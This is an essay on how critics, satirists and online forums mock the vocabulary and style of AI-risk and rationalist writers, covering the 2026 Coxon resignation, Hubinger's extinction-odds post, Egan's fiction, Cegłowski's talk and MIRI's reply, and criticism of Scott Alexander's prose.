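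A longer exchange began when a visitor considering a career in AI safety or animal welfare asked why a regular had called research on existential risk charlatanry. Another regular replied that nobody knows how intelligence works, and that it may be a set of trade-offs rather than one quantity that a machine can keep increasing. A very clever AI might still lose to human numbers and logistics. It might also have complicated motives, be unable to improve itself, or lack the factories and materials to do much harm. The second regular argued that rationalists can't measure any of these things, so they base their calculations on values that feel right. Since many of them are utilitarians who act on the results, a wrong guess could pull money and talent away from problems that certainly exist.

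Someone replied that of course nobody knew the answers, since hardly anybody was studying those questions, and that this was a reason to fund the work. Nobody sneered during the exchange, and the visitor thanked the regular for a different perspective and began to consider using the same skills in global health.

The doubt about self-improvement now looks like the weakest of the objections, because AI was speeding up AI research by September 2026, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported. The complaint that people invent their probabilities has held up better, and is now the usual reply to anyone who states one.

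The regulars also use jargon, which can be as hard for newcomers to follow as LessWrong's. In the same thread, a member tried to explain a joke about jocks and nerds using "high decouplers", the "meta level", scouts, hedgehogs and foxes, and the differences between half a dozen blogs. The visitor who had asked what the forum was for answered, "You might as well be speaking in Russian, lol." When someone suggested writing a plain description for newcomers, a regular said it would be no fun, because working out the sidebar was a rite of passage.

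### Cutting a post out of its conversation

The account @Lwrong_txt took the method to Twitter. The LessWrong Wiki lists it under SneerClub as "Pretty much the same thing on Twitter". Its name follows an old Twitter custom in which accounts ending in "_txt" post lines from elsewhere on the internet word for word, usually without naming the writer or saying what the line was replying to. SneerClub readers can often follow a link to check the source, but a line on a "_txt" account has to be funny on its own, which favours the oddest sentence in a discussion over the most representative one.

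Quote-posts later built this into the software by showing a user's comment above a box containing someone else's post. If a third person quotes the comment, their followers normally see the comment but not the post it was about. Screenshots remove more context because they don't link to the thread, and they stay the same even if the author later deletes or corrects the original.

Some jokes don't depend on cutting a quotation to make the speaker look bad. In late August 2026 an X user called Stuti posted a list of excuses for missing homework, ending with three AI civilisations that had risen and fallen inside her laptop while it was restarting. "My notes app and chrome tabs did not survive the third regime," she added. Torres (2026), a prominent critic of the rationalists, explains in *Humor and Dread* that she was parodying the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had described an incident with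 OpenAI's agents in terms of "AI civilizations". The joke applies his grand phrase to something small, so readers can enjoy it without having heard of him. It had about 80,000 views when Torres reprinted it in October.

### "Doomer" and "decel"

"Doomer" was an insult for other pessimists before accelerationists, who want faster AI development, applied it to people who warned about AI. In the 2000s people used it online for anyone who expected oil shortages to bring down civilisation, and around 2018 it became the name of a cartoon of a gloomy young man with a cigarette. From 2022 many accelerationists gathered on Twitter under the name "effective accelerationism", or "e/acc", a parody of "effective altruism".

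They also popularised "decel", short for "decelerationist". It rhymes with "incel", the name for a resentful online subculture of men who can't find sexual partners, so it works as an insult even on people who don't know what the argument is about. The investor Marc Andreessen expressed the same hostility more formally in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023, writing, "Our enemy is deceleration". In August 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong."

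"Doomer" and "decel" both blur distinctions that matter to the people they are applied to. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 99 per cent are both called "doomers", though they may want very different policies. A "decel" can be someone who would ban advanced AI or who would like another month of testing. "Doomer" also describes a temperament, which makes it easy to treat a claim about machines as a symptom of pessimism.

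By September 2026, "doomer" was no longer used only by accelerationists. The Fortune headline *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) used it as an ordinary adjective, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, of "doomer posting". Coxon told Time that the word was "kind of insane", because anyone could look up what the heads of the AI companies had said in public. Axios listed Elon Musk's estimate of up to 20 per cent, and a 25 per cent chance from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that things would go "really, really badly". These figures support Coxon's point, because if stating such odds makes someone a doomer, several of the people building the technology are doomers too.

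### Coxon resigns and Hubinger agrees

Coxon was 27. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, he joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on its GPT-4o model, and moved to Anthropic in 2026, where he stayed only a few months. On 8 September he announced his resignation on X, writing that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He had already given the story to the Wall Street Journal.

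Further down the thread, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he said that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. He insisted that this was not a marketing stunt and said that, if anything, executives and senior researchers chose their words for the press "to sound sensible" and admitted their fear in private.

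The post had over 150 million views by 10 September, according to Fortune (2026), and 169 million when Osterhout (2026) reproduced it in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* on 15 September. Lichtenberg compares it with a very similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and one by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic in February 2026, which drew about a million in two days. He thinks timing explains much of the difference, because the public had turned against data centres in the meantime.

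Evan Hubinger quoted the passage about earnest belief eighty-three minutes after Coxon's first post. Hubinger leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which works on making AI systems do what people intend. He said that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of this at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Two other safety researchers at the company, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

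According to Axios, people widely took Hubinger's post as either a dreadful gaffe or deliberate fear marketing, a few weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The jokes came quickly:

- Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* ran a line under the headline saying that the odds were just slightly less than the New York Jets' chance of reaching the play-offs. The Jets are an American football team famous for missing them.
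- Gizmodo promoted Coxon to "AI Doomlord" and recommended having his key sentence read aloud beside a campfire by someone holding a torch under their chin.
- Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, told Coxon he was surprised that anyone could reach such a definitive conclusion "after six weeks on the job".
- Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recast Hubinger's warning as a threat.
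- Stewartson (2026), in *AI could kill all humans!*, put Hubinger's exclamation in the headline and filed it under the "Unrelenting Psyops of the Chatbot Industrial Complex".

### Is the joke about the words or the speaker?

Some of these jokes depend on who wrote the quoted sentence. The Jets joke is about the number "10 per cent", and the campfire joke is about a sentence that sounds like a ghost story, so both would work whoever had written the originals. Bremmer's joke wouldn't work about someone else because it depends on Coxon's employment record. It is also a little unfair. Coxon had been at Anthropic only briefly, but Bremmer was replying to his first post, which said he had spent three years doing this research at two companies.

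Other people questioned Coxon's motives, which is also a charge against the speaker. Coxon answered this well in an interview with Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He had left two months before his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Hubinger couldn't give the same answer while still working at Anthropic.

Roon, the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee with a large following on X, both ridiculed and praised Yudkowsky in one exchange on 13 September. Somebody asked why important people in AI rarely engaged publicly with the arguments of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Roon replied that they weren't taken very seriously, and that they were so deep in "their sex cult and their high horse" that they didn't know how hard they had made it to engage with them. He said Soares had looked at home among the "many crazies" on Tucker Carlson's television show. Then he called Yudkowsky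 "one of the most powerful philosophers of this century" and a good man who had done much to save the world.

None of the insults is about anything Yudkowsky or Soares wrote. Roon's praise is better evidence of how people hear their language. He said he takes what Yudkowsky says quite seriously, but first has to "psychologically tamp down" an "immune reaction". Roon is an admirer, yet he reports feeling dislike for the messengers before he considers their argument. Plainer wording might not do much to reduce that reaction.

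The exchange would also be very easy to quote selectively. Roon would look like an OpenAI insider who holds Yudkowsky in contempt if a screenshot showed only his first reply, and like a disciple if it showed only his second. *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (Gyges, 2026) is as hostile as its title suggests, but it prints both replies and points out the contradiction.

### Hubinger's post, read whole

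Hubinger's post is short, and almost everyone who quoted it trimmed it a little. Axios gave his first sentence without the exclamation mark. Stewartson kept the exclamation mark but cut the words about earnest belief, which made Hubinger's confirmation of what he and his colleagues thought read like an advertising slogan. The Tom's Hardware story opens with Hubinger warning of a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies while reassuring the public that Anthropic is "trying its best". The sentence is very funny. In the original, "trying its best" is followed immediately by a "but" and an admission that the company doesn't know how to solve the problem.

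Hubinger took the phrase "earnestly believe" from the Coxon post he was answering, and repeated it to confirm it. Without that post, the phrase seems an odd one to volunteer, and "really do" in front of it makes him sound as if he is protesting too much. Coxon had used it because he expected people to suspect a stunt, and they did. Goedecke reports in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that many readers refused to believe that AI researchers thought this way, and explained the posts as publicity or an attempt to raise share prices. Even readers who saw both posts could miss part of Coxon's, because the copy Osterhout embedded cuts it off after "I hear the same people express fear", just before the word "privately".

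Axios also applied Coxon's deadline to all three Anthropic researchers when it wrote that they were warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Coxon had said "by the end of the decade", which leaves about four years, but Hubinger's 10 per cent estimate covered the next ten. Hubinger had invited the confusion by calling Coxon correct, but he had not put a 10 per cent chance on extinction by 2030.

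So the "psyops" and "threat" jokes aren't very accurate. Hubinger stated a belief he had reason to think people doubted, then said something damaging about his own employer, which makes it unlikely that he was trying to sell shares. Newport's word "threatened" is wrong about what Hubinger was doing, but it partly fits Anthropic's position. If the owner of a chemical plant tells the neighbours that it may well explode and then keeps running it, they may not care much whether that counts as a warning or a threat.

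In plain words, Hubinger's post reads roughly: "He's right. My colleagues and I think AI could kill everybody. I'd put the chance at more than one in ten over the next ten years. I think my company is doing what it can, but we don't know how to prevent this, and I'm not confident that we'll find out in time." This version is no less alarming than the original and hardly any plainer, because Hubinger's only technical phrase was "solve alignment for superintelligence". Clearer vocabulary would not have prevented the mockery, because people found it ridiculous, or frightening, that a company was building something its own staff thought might kill everyone.

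Friendly readers did have trouble, mostly with the number and with whether he meant it. Axios called the researchers' way of talking a "probabilistic dialect" that sounds foreign to most people, and explained that inside a lab 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Gold (2026) objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that stating a probability implies an expertise nobody has. The exclamation mark probably added to the confusion, since most people wouldn't use one when warning of a possible extinction.

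People who are regularly mocked this way have mostly stopped responding. In *De-sneering my life*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a frequent target of SneerClub, writes that he looked through his most persistent attackers' other posts and decided that they came across as "angry, depressed, pathetic". A few days after the mathematician Michael Atiyah died, one of them had insulted him in a thread commemorating him.

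## How do novels and critical books satirise the language?

Parody in a novel, unlike parody on SneerClub, has to work for readers who have never heard of LessWrong. The Australian science-fiction writer Greg Egan attempted this in *Zendegi* (2010), a novel about virtual reality and brain mapping set in a near-future Iran. Early in the book, a stranger named Nate Caplan calls on Nasim, one of the scientists, and tells her, "My IQ is one hundred and sixty." He is in perfect health and offers to pay half a million dollars to be the first person copied into a computer. As she forces the door shut, he pants that she can always reach him through his blog, "Overpowering Falsehood dot com".

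### What Egan copied

The LessWrong post *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book* quotes a review that matches Egan's inventions to their originals. Egan's character Caplan has a blog called Overpowering Falsehood, which stands in for Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky wrote before LessWrong. Egan's version keeps the grammar of the name but changes the fairly humble aim of overcoming your own biases into one that sounds grandiose.

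The novel also has a Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project. "Benign" replaces the "Friendly" of "Friendly AI", "bootstrap" refers to an AI that keeps redesigning itself, and the first two words abbreviate to BS. The project's backers promise a machine that will design a better successor, which will do the same in turn, until "a being of truly God-like powers" emerges within weeks or perhaps hours. They persuade a billionaire called Churchland to give them his fortune. He sees no point in resisting, since al-Qaeda might otherwise build a despotic superintelligence first. He dies disappointed, and the project turns his five billion dollars into "padded salaries and empty verbiage". Fifteen years after the first pitch, a spokesperson named Esch is still promising a "Class Three Emergent Godlet" within five years.

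Egan accurately summarises the self-improvement argument, the scenario that LessWrong's users call FOOM. His portrayal of the people who worry about it is less accurate, because he has Esch talk like an optimist. Esch says that every machine in the chain will be kinder than the last "by definition", and that the outcome is simply a matter of logic. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would be dangerous unless somebody solved a very hard problem first, and his institute existed largely to work on that problem.

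The reviewer quoted on LessWrong judged Egan too nice to satirise by nastiness and "not accurate enough at mimicry" to do it by mockery. Caplan supports the point about mimicry, because he hardly uses the dialect. He boasts about his IQ but never states a prior or updates on anything. A commenter beneath the post noticed that he also never struggles with *akrasia*, the Greek word for weakness of will that rationalists use when they can't make themselves work. The same commenter thought that if Egan had telephoned a few members or gone to a meetup, he would have found people who agreed with him about a good deal. Another suggested that you could write a factual book about the community, call it science fiction, and have reviewers complain that it was exaggerated.

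Egan's mockery was awkward for LessWrong because many people there loved his books. Yudkowsky had called Egan's *Permutation City* the best science-fiction book ever written and said that a passage in *Diaspora* changed his whole way of thinking about the future of AI. One of the highest-voted comments on the forum quoted a line from Egan's story "Crystal Nights", in which a character describes the modern version of Pascal's wager as "sucking up to as many Transhumanists as possible" in case one of them becomes God. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits, including death.

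Egan's satire rests on an argument that the novel doesn't spell out. He thinks humans have already crossed the threshold that matters, because anyone who can reason abstractly can in principle follow any other reasoner. In the same way, he says, his 1988 Amiga could be programmed to do any calculation that his 2008 iMac can do, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. Billion-year-old aliens would know more than we do, but he thinks we could understand them with enough time and a very large notebook. Commenters on LessWrong replied that a slower thinker doesn't get that time, because the aliens, or the AI, needn't wait for anyone to catch up.

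### "X is the mind-killer"

Egan returned to the subject, imitating the language more accurately, in "Death and the Gorgon", a story published in *Asimov's* magazine in early 2024. A Colorado sheriff investigates the destruction of a vault of frozen heads and finds that a charity called Optimized Giving, a fictional version of effective altruism, has been recruiting dying people as assassins in exchange for free cryonic freezing. The narrator describes how the charity's web forums wore down a bright teenager with "inane slogans pimped up as profound insights", all of the form "X is the mind-killer".

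The original slogan, "Politics is the mind-killer", is the title of an essay by Yudkowsky and adapts a line about fear from the novel *Dune*. It means that people reason worse once a subject becomes a contest between political sides. Egan's complaint is roughly that the slogan dresses up a sensible but somewhat obvious point. He exaggerates when he says that the X in "X is the mind-killer" could be anything that threatened the group's delusions, but regular readers of LessWrong will recognise the habit of turning a warning into a motto.

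*Comment on "Death and the Gorgon"*, a LessWrong review, says the subculture deserves satire, and the reviewer admits belonging to it. The review confirms many of Egan's details. Effective altruists generally don't treat climate change as a threat to humanity's existence, and when a professor in the story says that Optimized Giving regards any delay in settling space as equivalent to murder, the reviewer calls this a somewhat uncharitable paraphrase of a real paper by Nick Bostrom. The reviewer objects that Egan lists the forums' worries, calls them "stale clichés from fifty-year-old science fiction", and says no more about them, though an idea isn't false just because novelists thought of it first.

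The reviewer concedes that satire may be the wrong place for counterarguments, which take up space and delay the plot, but Egan includes one. His sheriff compares people who imagine they control the happiness of the next trillion years to a child who hopes to beat the speed of light by twirling a rope millions of miles long. The joke contains the objection that a small action now may not have effects that far into the future. When a Twitter user said that the LessWrong crowd liked his books, Egan replied that some of them preferred the "early, funny ones" that came before the cult and so didn't mock it.

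Andrew Hickey's *The Basilisk Murders*, a detective novel set at a conference about the Singularity (the moment when machines surpass us and history becomes unpredictable), takes its title from Roko's basilisk. David Gerard, who had by then been mocking LessWrong for years, promoted it on his blog. His *Bitcoin in popular culture* (2017) reprinted part of the first chapter under a heading about "the sort of person who runs Singularity conferences". wwhyte, a StoryGraph reviewer with no stake in the delegates' beliefs, enjoyed the mystery but wanted the heroine to argue with those beliefs, and was disappointed that her case came down to "eh, it's stupid, innit". The heroine also had little patience with why the delegates might need to believe in living for ever.

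### Cegłowski's cat

On 29 October 2016, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk in Zagreb satirising Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which argues that a machine that surpassed human intelligence could quickly escape our control. He published the text on his site, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016).

Cegłowski starts by being fair. He sets out six premises that the argument needs:

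1. Thinking minds exist.
2. They arise from ordinary physics.
3. Minds much cleverer than ours are possible.
4. Computers can still get a great deal smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would work at a computer's speed.
6. It would want to improve itself, whatever else it wanted.

Then he titles the conclusion "RAAAAAAR!" and retells the whole story with a robot built to be funny. Its designers let it help with its own redesign. One weekend it rewrites itself over and over, and on Monday it greets them with a joke so good that they die laughing. The rest of humanity follows. When survivors beg it to stop, its witty, self-deprecating explanation kills them immediately. The robot then builds spaceships to look for new audiences.

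Cegłowski says this is a caricature, meant to "vaccinate" his listeners, but it also explains the ideas well enough that a newcomer needs no glossary. It covers what recursive self-improvement is and why a machine might kill people without hating them.

Cegłowski mocks the language itself when he reads out Yudkowsky's definition of coherent extrapolated volition, the design that Roko thought nobody should build. It starts with "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and goes on to wishes that "cohere rather than interfere". "How's that for a design document?" Cegłowski asks. "Now go write the code." It is slightly unfair to judge the sentence as a specification, because Yudkowsky introduced it as a poetic summary. But there is a real gap in the plan, because a programmer still wouldn't know where to begin if the definition were put plainly, as "do what we would ask for if we were wiser".

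Most of the other jokes also contain arguments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, answers these arguments one by one in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017).

| The joke | The argument without it | MIRI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence might spend all its time blogging about the risk of superintelligence | Nobody can define intelligence, so it may not be something a machine can keep increasing | Drop the word and little changes: some abilities help with nearly every problem, and computers are easier to upgrade than brains |
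| Stephen Hawking can't talk his cat into a carrier | Brilliance gives little control over a creature that thinks differently, especially without a working body | An AI with an internet connection could hire someone to do it |
| Emus beat the Australian army in the 1930s | The cleverer side can lose | Repeated contests favour the side that learns, as rats have found |
| We can't even build a secure webcam | Engineers won't get a machine's values right at the first attempt | True, so give it limited tasks and design for mistakes |
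| The paper-clip machine would write poems about paper clips | Complex minds probably have complex motives | A company is complex and can still pursue one simple goal, its own value |
| A brilliant roommate did nothing but smoke cannabis and play *World of Warcraft* | Clever minds needn't be ambitious | Laziness is hard to specify and nobody profits from building it |
| We would be changing the AI's nappies for decades | Minds need years of experience to develop | Software can pack a lifetime's practice into far less time, as the Go program AlphaGo did |
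| The castaways on *Gilligan's Island* couldn't build a boat | Our power comes from civilisation, not from single minds | Copies of an AI could work together and share whatever one of them learned |

Hawking's cat is the most memorable of these arguments and one of the weakest, because you can influence people through email, money or blackmail, and none of these works on a cat. The webcam argument is much better, and MIRI largely accepted it.

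The second half of the talk is about the believers. Cegłowski imagines strangers in funny robes who come to the door with an irrefutable argument that a UFO is on its way. He thinks you should judge them by the robes anyway. He then lists what belief in superintelligence does to people. They get a religion in which they build God themselves, with four separate routes to immortality. Rich men come to think they are Batman. The belief also rewards outlandish ideas and draws attention away from surveillance and other harm that AI was already doing.

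One critic of the rationalists borrows Scott Alexander's awkward phrase "epistemic learned helplessness" to show why a clever argument might deserve suspicion, and he immediately explains what it means. Alexander had noticed that crank histories always convinced him until he read the rebuttal, and concluded that he was too easily persuaded to trust his own sense of conviction.

MIRI answers Cegłowski's point about the robes by arguing that you can mock a clown who says 2+2=4 as easily as one who says 2+2=5, so an objection helps you tell them apart only if it works better against the false claim. This is a strong reply, but MIRI also wrote, "As a Bayesian, I agree that we should update on surface-level evidence", and added that argument "screens off" evidence from authority. In other words, looking like a crank counts slightly against someone until you have heard their reasons. Anyone who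 laughed at Cegłowski's talk and then clicked through to MIRI's reply immediately met rationalist jargon in a passage about not judging people by how strange they seem.

Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended the talk in June 2026, nearly ten years after Cegłowski gave it. The article described his target as "AI doomerism", although his own term was "AI alarmism".

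### Sandifer's horror story

Elizabeth Sandifer's *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, sent to its Kickstarter backers in 2016, treats the rationalists as characters in a horror story. Sandifer, a critic who has also written about Alexander's prose, focuses on Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Land, and Mencius Moldbug, the pen name of the software developer Curtis Yarvin. Land and Moldbug are leading writers of neoreaction, a far-right movement hostile to democracy. One backer, owlectomy (2016), called the book "philosophy-as-horror" and found it weird, thoughtful and accessible, with detours through *Paradise Lost*, William Blake and the television series *Hannibal*.

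Sandifer looks for what a writer's argument keeps suggesting but the writer won't say. In an extract from *Neoreaction a Basilisk* that she posted on her site, Eruditorum Press, she finds Marxism behind everything Moldbug writes about an elite that suppresses the obviously better way to run society. A reader who knows a little Marx, she says, will keep thinking of the dictatorship of the proletariat. She calls Moldbug a failed Marxist in the sense that Jupiter is a failed star, one that fell just short of the mass it needed to ignite. Anybody can test the comparison with Marxism by reading Moldbug. With her title, she makes a similar point about Yudkowsky, whose premises led to the basilisk, an idea on his own forum that he then tried to ban.

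Apart from the jokes, much of Sandifer's case for grouping Yudkowsky with neoreactionaries such as Moldbug consists of connections. Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky* lists them. Moldbug commented on Overcoming Bias when Yudkowsky wrote there. The investor Peter Thiel, whom Sandifer calls a "PayPal mafia sugar daddy", backed both men. Former members told her that a significant part of LessWrong had once been vocally neoreactionary. She also reports that Moldbug rejected Yudkowsky's ideas, and she denies implying that Yudkowsky is a neoreactionary. The connections help show who was reading whom, but not whether an AI would be dangerous or whether Yudkowsky explained the danger clearly.

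In a 2022 Current Affairs interview, *The Strange and Terrifying Ideas of Neoreactionaries*, Sandifer introduced Yudkowsky as someone who "would describe himself as an AI researcher" and has no computer science qualifications. Like Bremmer's joke about Coxon's six weeks at Anthropic, this one is about the person rather than the language.

Some rationalists replied in kind. Eruditorum Press' *Basilisk a Reaction*, her round-up of the response, links to two reviews in which Yudkowsky's admirers tried to imitate her style or deconstruct her as she had deconstructed him. She rated the deconstruction "middling", which she thought was a very good result for a first attempt. She had more praise for the same critic's main review, because he had seriously tried to understand the book before deciding it wasn't for him. Yudkowsky's own comment was "[CENSORED]", a decent joke because her readers knew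 him best for censoring something.

Another sympathiser, the StoryGraph reviewer mesh_cos, avoided the book as a student because everything they had heard suggested it was "a deliberate misreading" of a culture they associated with scientific literacy and openness to changing one's mind. A book that looks for unintended meanings in what people say will always be open to that charge, and it is a poor guide to what they meant.

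Adam Becker, a science journalist trained as an astrophysicist, is much more direct. His *More Everything Forever* came out in 2025, the same year as *The AI Con*, which openly defends ridicule. Becker argues that Silicon Valley's plans for superintelligence, digital immortality and cities on Mars rest on bad science and serve the people who sell them. His best parody is the title, which reduces futurist writing to a child's demand for more. Most of the book is argument that readers can check claim by claim.

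### When the science fiction came true

Egan, Hickey's heroine and Becker all rely on the idea that very powerful AI belongs in science fiction. Egan was especially scornful. Google's search page kept showing his biography with a photo of a different Greg Egan, and by 2016 he was citing this as proof that it was "laughable" to think Google's "AI" would ever make sense of information on the web. His complaint about the photo was fair, but his prediction has proved completely wrong.

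Jokes that rely on readers dismissing powerful AI as a cliché from old paperbacks no longer work, because nobody can now dismiss it. In November 2026 a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed that had been unsolved since 1859. By then AI was also writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. The last line of "Death and the Gorgon", about making computers competent enough to bring down "the fools who believe that they're going to be omnipotent", already reads oddly.

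Cegłowski was more careful, since he accepted that minds far cleverer than ours might be possible. He also correctly said in 2016 that AI was succeeding because engineers poured enormous amounts of data into fairly simple networks, which is broadly how they built today's systems. He was wrong to think that such networks offered no way into self-improvement, "short of retraining on even more data", because AI now speeds up the research that produces its successors. His argument about nappies has also dated badly, and so has the one about the cat, because AI agents send messages, run programs and use websites without needing arms.

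He compared AI risk to string theory because it was fun to think about but "completely inaccessible to experiment". The comparison was fair when he made it, and MIRI admitted that the difficulty of testing predictions was a huge problem. Researchers can now run experiments on capable systems, but not on a superintelligence, because none exists.

The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't vindicate everything the satirists mocked. Esch promises that a Godlet will run the planet within two or three hours of being switched on, and nothing that happened in 2026 makes that timetable less silly. Egan's claim about the Amiga and the notebook also partly holds, because people might have proved the hypothesis unaided given enough centuries. But they had failed to prove it in 167 years, which gives some support to the commenters who told him that speed matters.

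The jokes about wording work whether or not AI succeeds. "Overpowering Falsehood" is as good a name for a pompous blog now as it was in 2010. Cegłowski quotes a passage in which Bostrom measures the happiness of future people in teardrops of joy, enough to refill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia, and remarks that this is a heavy thing to lay on a twenty-year-old developer. That remark still holds, and a reader who takes the risk seriously may wince at the teardrops more than a sceptic does. Becker's case against living on Mars doesn't depend on AI failing either, since the soil is toxic however clever machines become.

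Cegłowski's joke about the webcam works better now than it did in 2016. He used it to argue that we could never build a superintelligence with reliably good values, and his audience could laugh because nobody seemed close to building one. Ten years later, Evan Hubinger admitted that Anthropic still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence.

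## Why do stock phrases, length and a calm tone attract parody?

Cegłowski got a laugh from a single sentence of Yudkowsky's, but other critics object to habits that readers notice after dozens of posts. The writers repeat the same few phrases, spend thousands of words on an argument that would fit on a page, and stay calm while discussing the death of everyone on Earth. Plainer vocabulary would remove the stock phrases but do little about the length or the calm tone.

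### How a phrase wears out

In *Rat Traps*, Han treats rationalist blogging as a literary genre that went stale once others began imitating it. In his view, a device is a technique the first time someone uses it, a pattern the second time, a gimmick the third, and a cliché after that. "Epistemic status" followed this progression once other bloggers copied it from Alexander. Han compares such terms to "late capitalism" and "lived experience", which also meant something before people overused them.

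Only two of the eight terms on Han's bingo card, "inferential distance" and "ugh field", are the community's own. "Bayesian" and "updating" come from statistics, "orthogonal" from geometry, "over-indexed" from market research and "legibility" from James C. Scott. The political blogger Kevin Drum popularised "nutpicking" in 2006. Using all eight gives a writer away, because it suggests that they have been reading the same things as everybody else. Han thinks this is true. He lists a "shadow canon" of books that Silicon Valley's bloggers keep citing, including Scott's *Seeing Like a State* and Robert Caro's *The Power Broker*, and complains that otherwise the bloggers mostly cite one another.

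Han expects rationalists to answer that this is only a matter of style, and he argues that style affects what people believe. He contrasts "Fame can change you" with John Updike's line "Celebrity is a mask that eats into the face," which makes much the same point. In his view, most readers will skim a stock phrase like the first, even if it is true, because they have heard it so often, whereas a fresh phrase makes them consider the idea again. Han adds that people resist being persuaded in a dialect they don't speak, and that rationalist posts seem to be written for readers who already belong to the community.

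One problem with his argument is that Updike's line is more memorable than the plain one but no better supported, and a striking phrase can make a false idea stick as well as a true one. People who want to judge claims by the evidence therefore have some reason to prefer the plain version. But that doesn't justify a phrase like "inferential distance", which isn't plain English.

The bingo card is fair as a joke about repetition, which writers could stop at any time, but it would be mostly wrong as a joke about invented words.

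### Yudkowsky's helpful friends

Han also complains about Yudkowsky's dialogue. In a 2024 post, Yudkowsky doubts that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, could end poverty, because a hundredfold rise in productivity since the invention of farming hasn't done so. Some of his friends object that poor people in rich countries aren't really poor by historical standards. Their objection is an unbroken paragraph of 181 words that sets up Yudkowsky's answer. He then invents a country called Anoxistan, where people who can't afford anything better get an enormous free flat. Han calls the result a "didactic one-man show" with very little evidence in it.

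This is a little harsh, since philosophers have invented agreeable characters to argue with since Plato, and 181 words is more room than most writers give an opponent. Han also admits that Yudkowsky's step-by-step reasoning can be deeply satisfying when the ideas fall into place like dominoes. But an invented character can only raise objections the author has already thought of, and these conversations are long.

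Yudkowsky's next most recent post at the time was another dialogue, about 7,700 words long, on whether to trust past observations or theory. Han read all of it before finding the top comment, which picked out one paragraph that summed up most of the post. The commenter, who was reading LessWrong by choice, had the same trouble as Han and wasn't sure that the rest said enough to justify the length.

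### Does Alexander's length hide weak arguments?

Han finds the length boring, but Elizabeth Sandifer makes the more serious accusation that it deceives readers. In her essay "The Beigeness, or How to Kill People with Bad Writing", she says that Alexander writes with a "logorrheic beigeness", meaning that his prose is long-winded and bland. She argues that his readers feel they are thinking hard about serious matters, when they are really getting a long series of small, shoddy arguments, spread so thinly that "smoking guns are hard to find, which is of course the point."

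"Of course the point" is a claim about Alexander's intentions, but he has given a more ordinary explanation. He once wrote that a post takes him a couple of hours, and that he doesn't see why other people find writing so much slower than talking. Someone who writes as fast as he talks will produce long posts without planning to hide anything in them. The blog post *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* (2024) quotes this remark as an admission of carelessness. It endorses Sandifer's thesis, though it quibbles with some of her criticisms, and it collects more cases that readers can check against Alexander's own words.

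In one of these cases, Kevin Drum couldn't see how Alexander could believe two things he had written about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. Alexander had written that the FDA does stupid and destructive things "every single hour of every single day", and elsewhere that its staff "usually carry out their mandate well". He had added that the FDA's failures are rare enough to make the news, which can't be true of something that happens every hour. A defender might say that an agency can do a badly designed job well, but that wouldn't resolve this contradiction.

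Another case concerns ivermectin, a drug for parasites that some people promoted as a Covid-19 treatment. Alexander accused a group of Israeli researchers of hiding their main result, probably because it was negative, and joked that they were doing what you do "when your primary outcome is boring and you're angry". The main result was positive, and they had reported it in their paper's summary. After the writer Alexandros Marinos had pressed him for almost a year, Alexander conceded that the accusation was wrong and the joke offensive. Marinos says he found 98 errors and misrepresentations in Alexander's piece. His count may be unreliable because he was defending ivermectin, which didn't help Covid patients in the large trials, but Alexander's retraction doesn't depend on it.

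The ivermectin case supports part of Sandifer's charge, because Alexander used a joke in place of an argument, and a reader who laughed had little reason to check the paper. But the word "beige" doesn't fit the offending passages. One is furious and the other is funny, and they are probably the liveliest lines in their posts. Critics also found them easily enough, since Alexander had made definite claims about a named agency and an identifiable study.

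Alexander describes his writing methods in the Slate Star Codex post *Nonfiction Writing Advice*, and an unfriendly reader could quote much of it against him. He recommends short paragraphs and numbered sections because people will happily read something long if they can be "tricked into thinking it's a series of small things". He also recommends "microhumor", tiny jokes that don't make anyone laugh out loud, such as the phrase "may or may not doom us all", where a cautious opening leads to an alarming end. He sometimes hedges, then, because it's funny. He says humour is also disarming, since it is hard to hate someone who is making you laugh.

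Alexander also shows how words such as "first", "likewise" and "so" hold an argument together. His example argues for an unnamed claim X using evidence from augury and haruspicy, the Roman arts of telling the future from birds and from entrails, with letters of the alphabet in place of the facts. It reads very well, and he calls it "nice and tight". The example strongly supports Sandifer's point that a passage can feel rigorous without any content.

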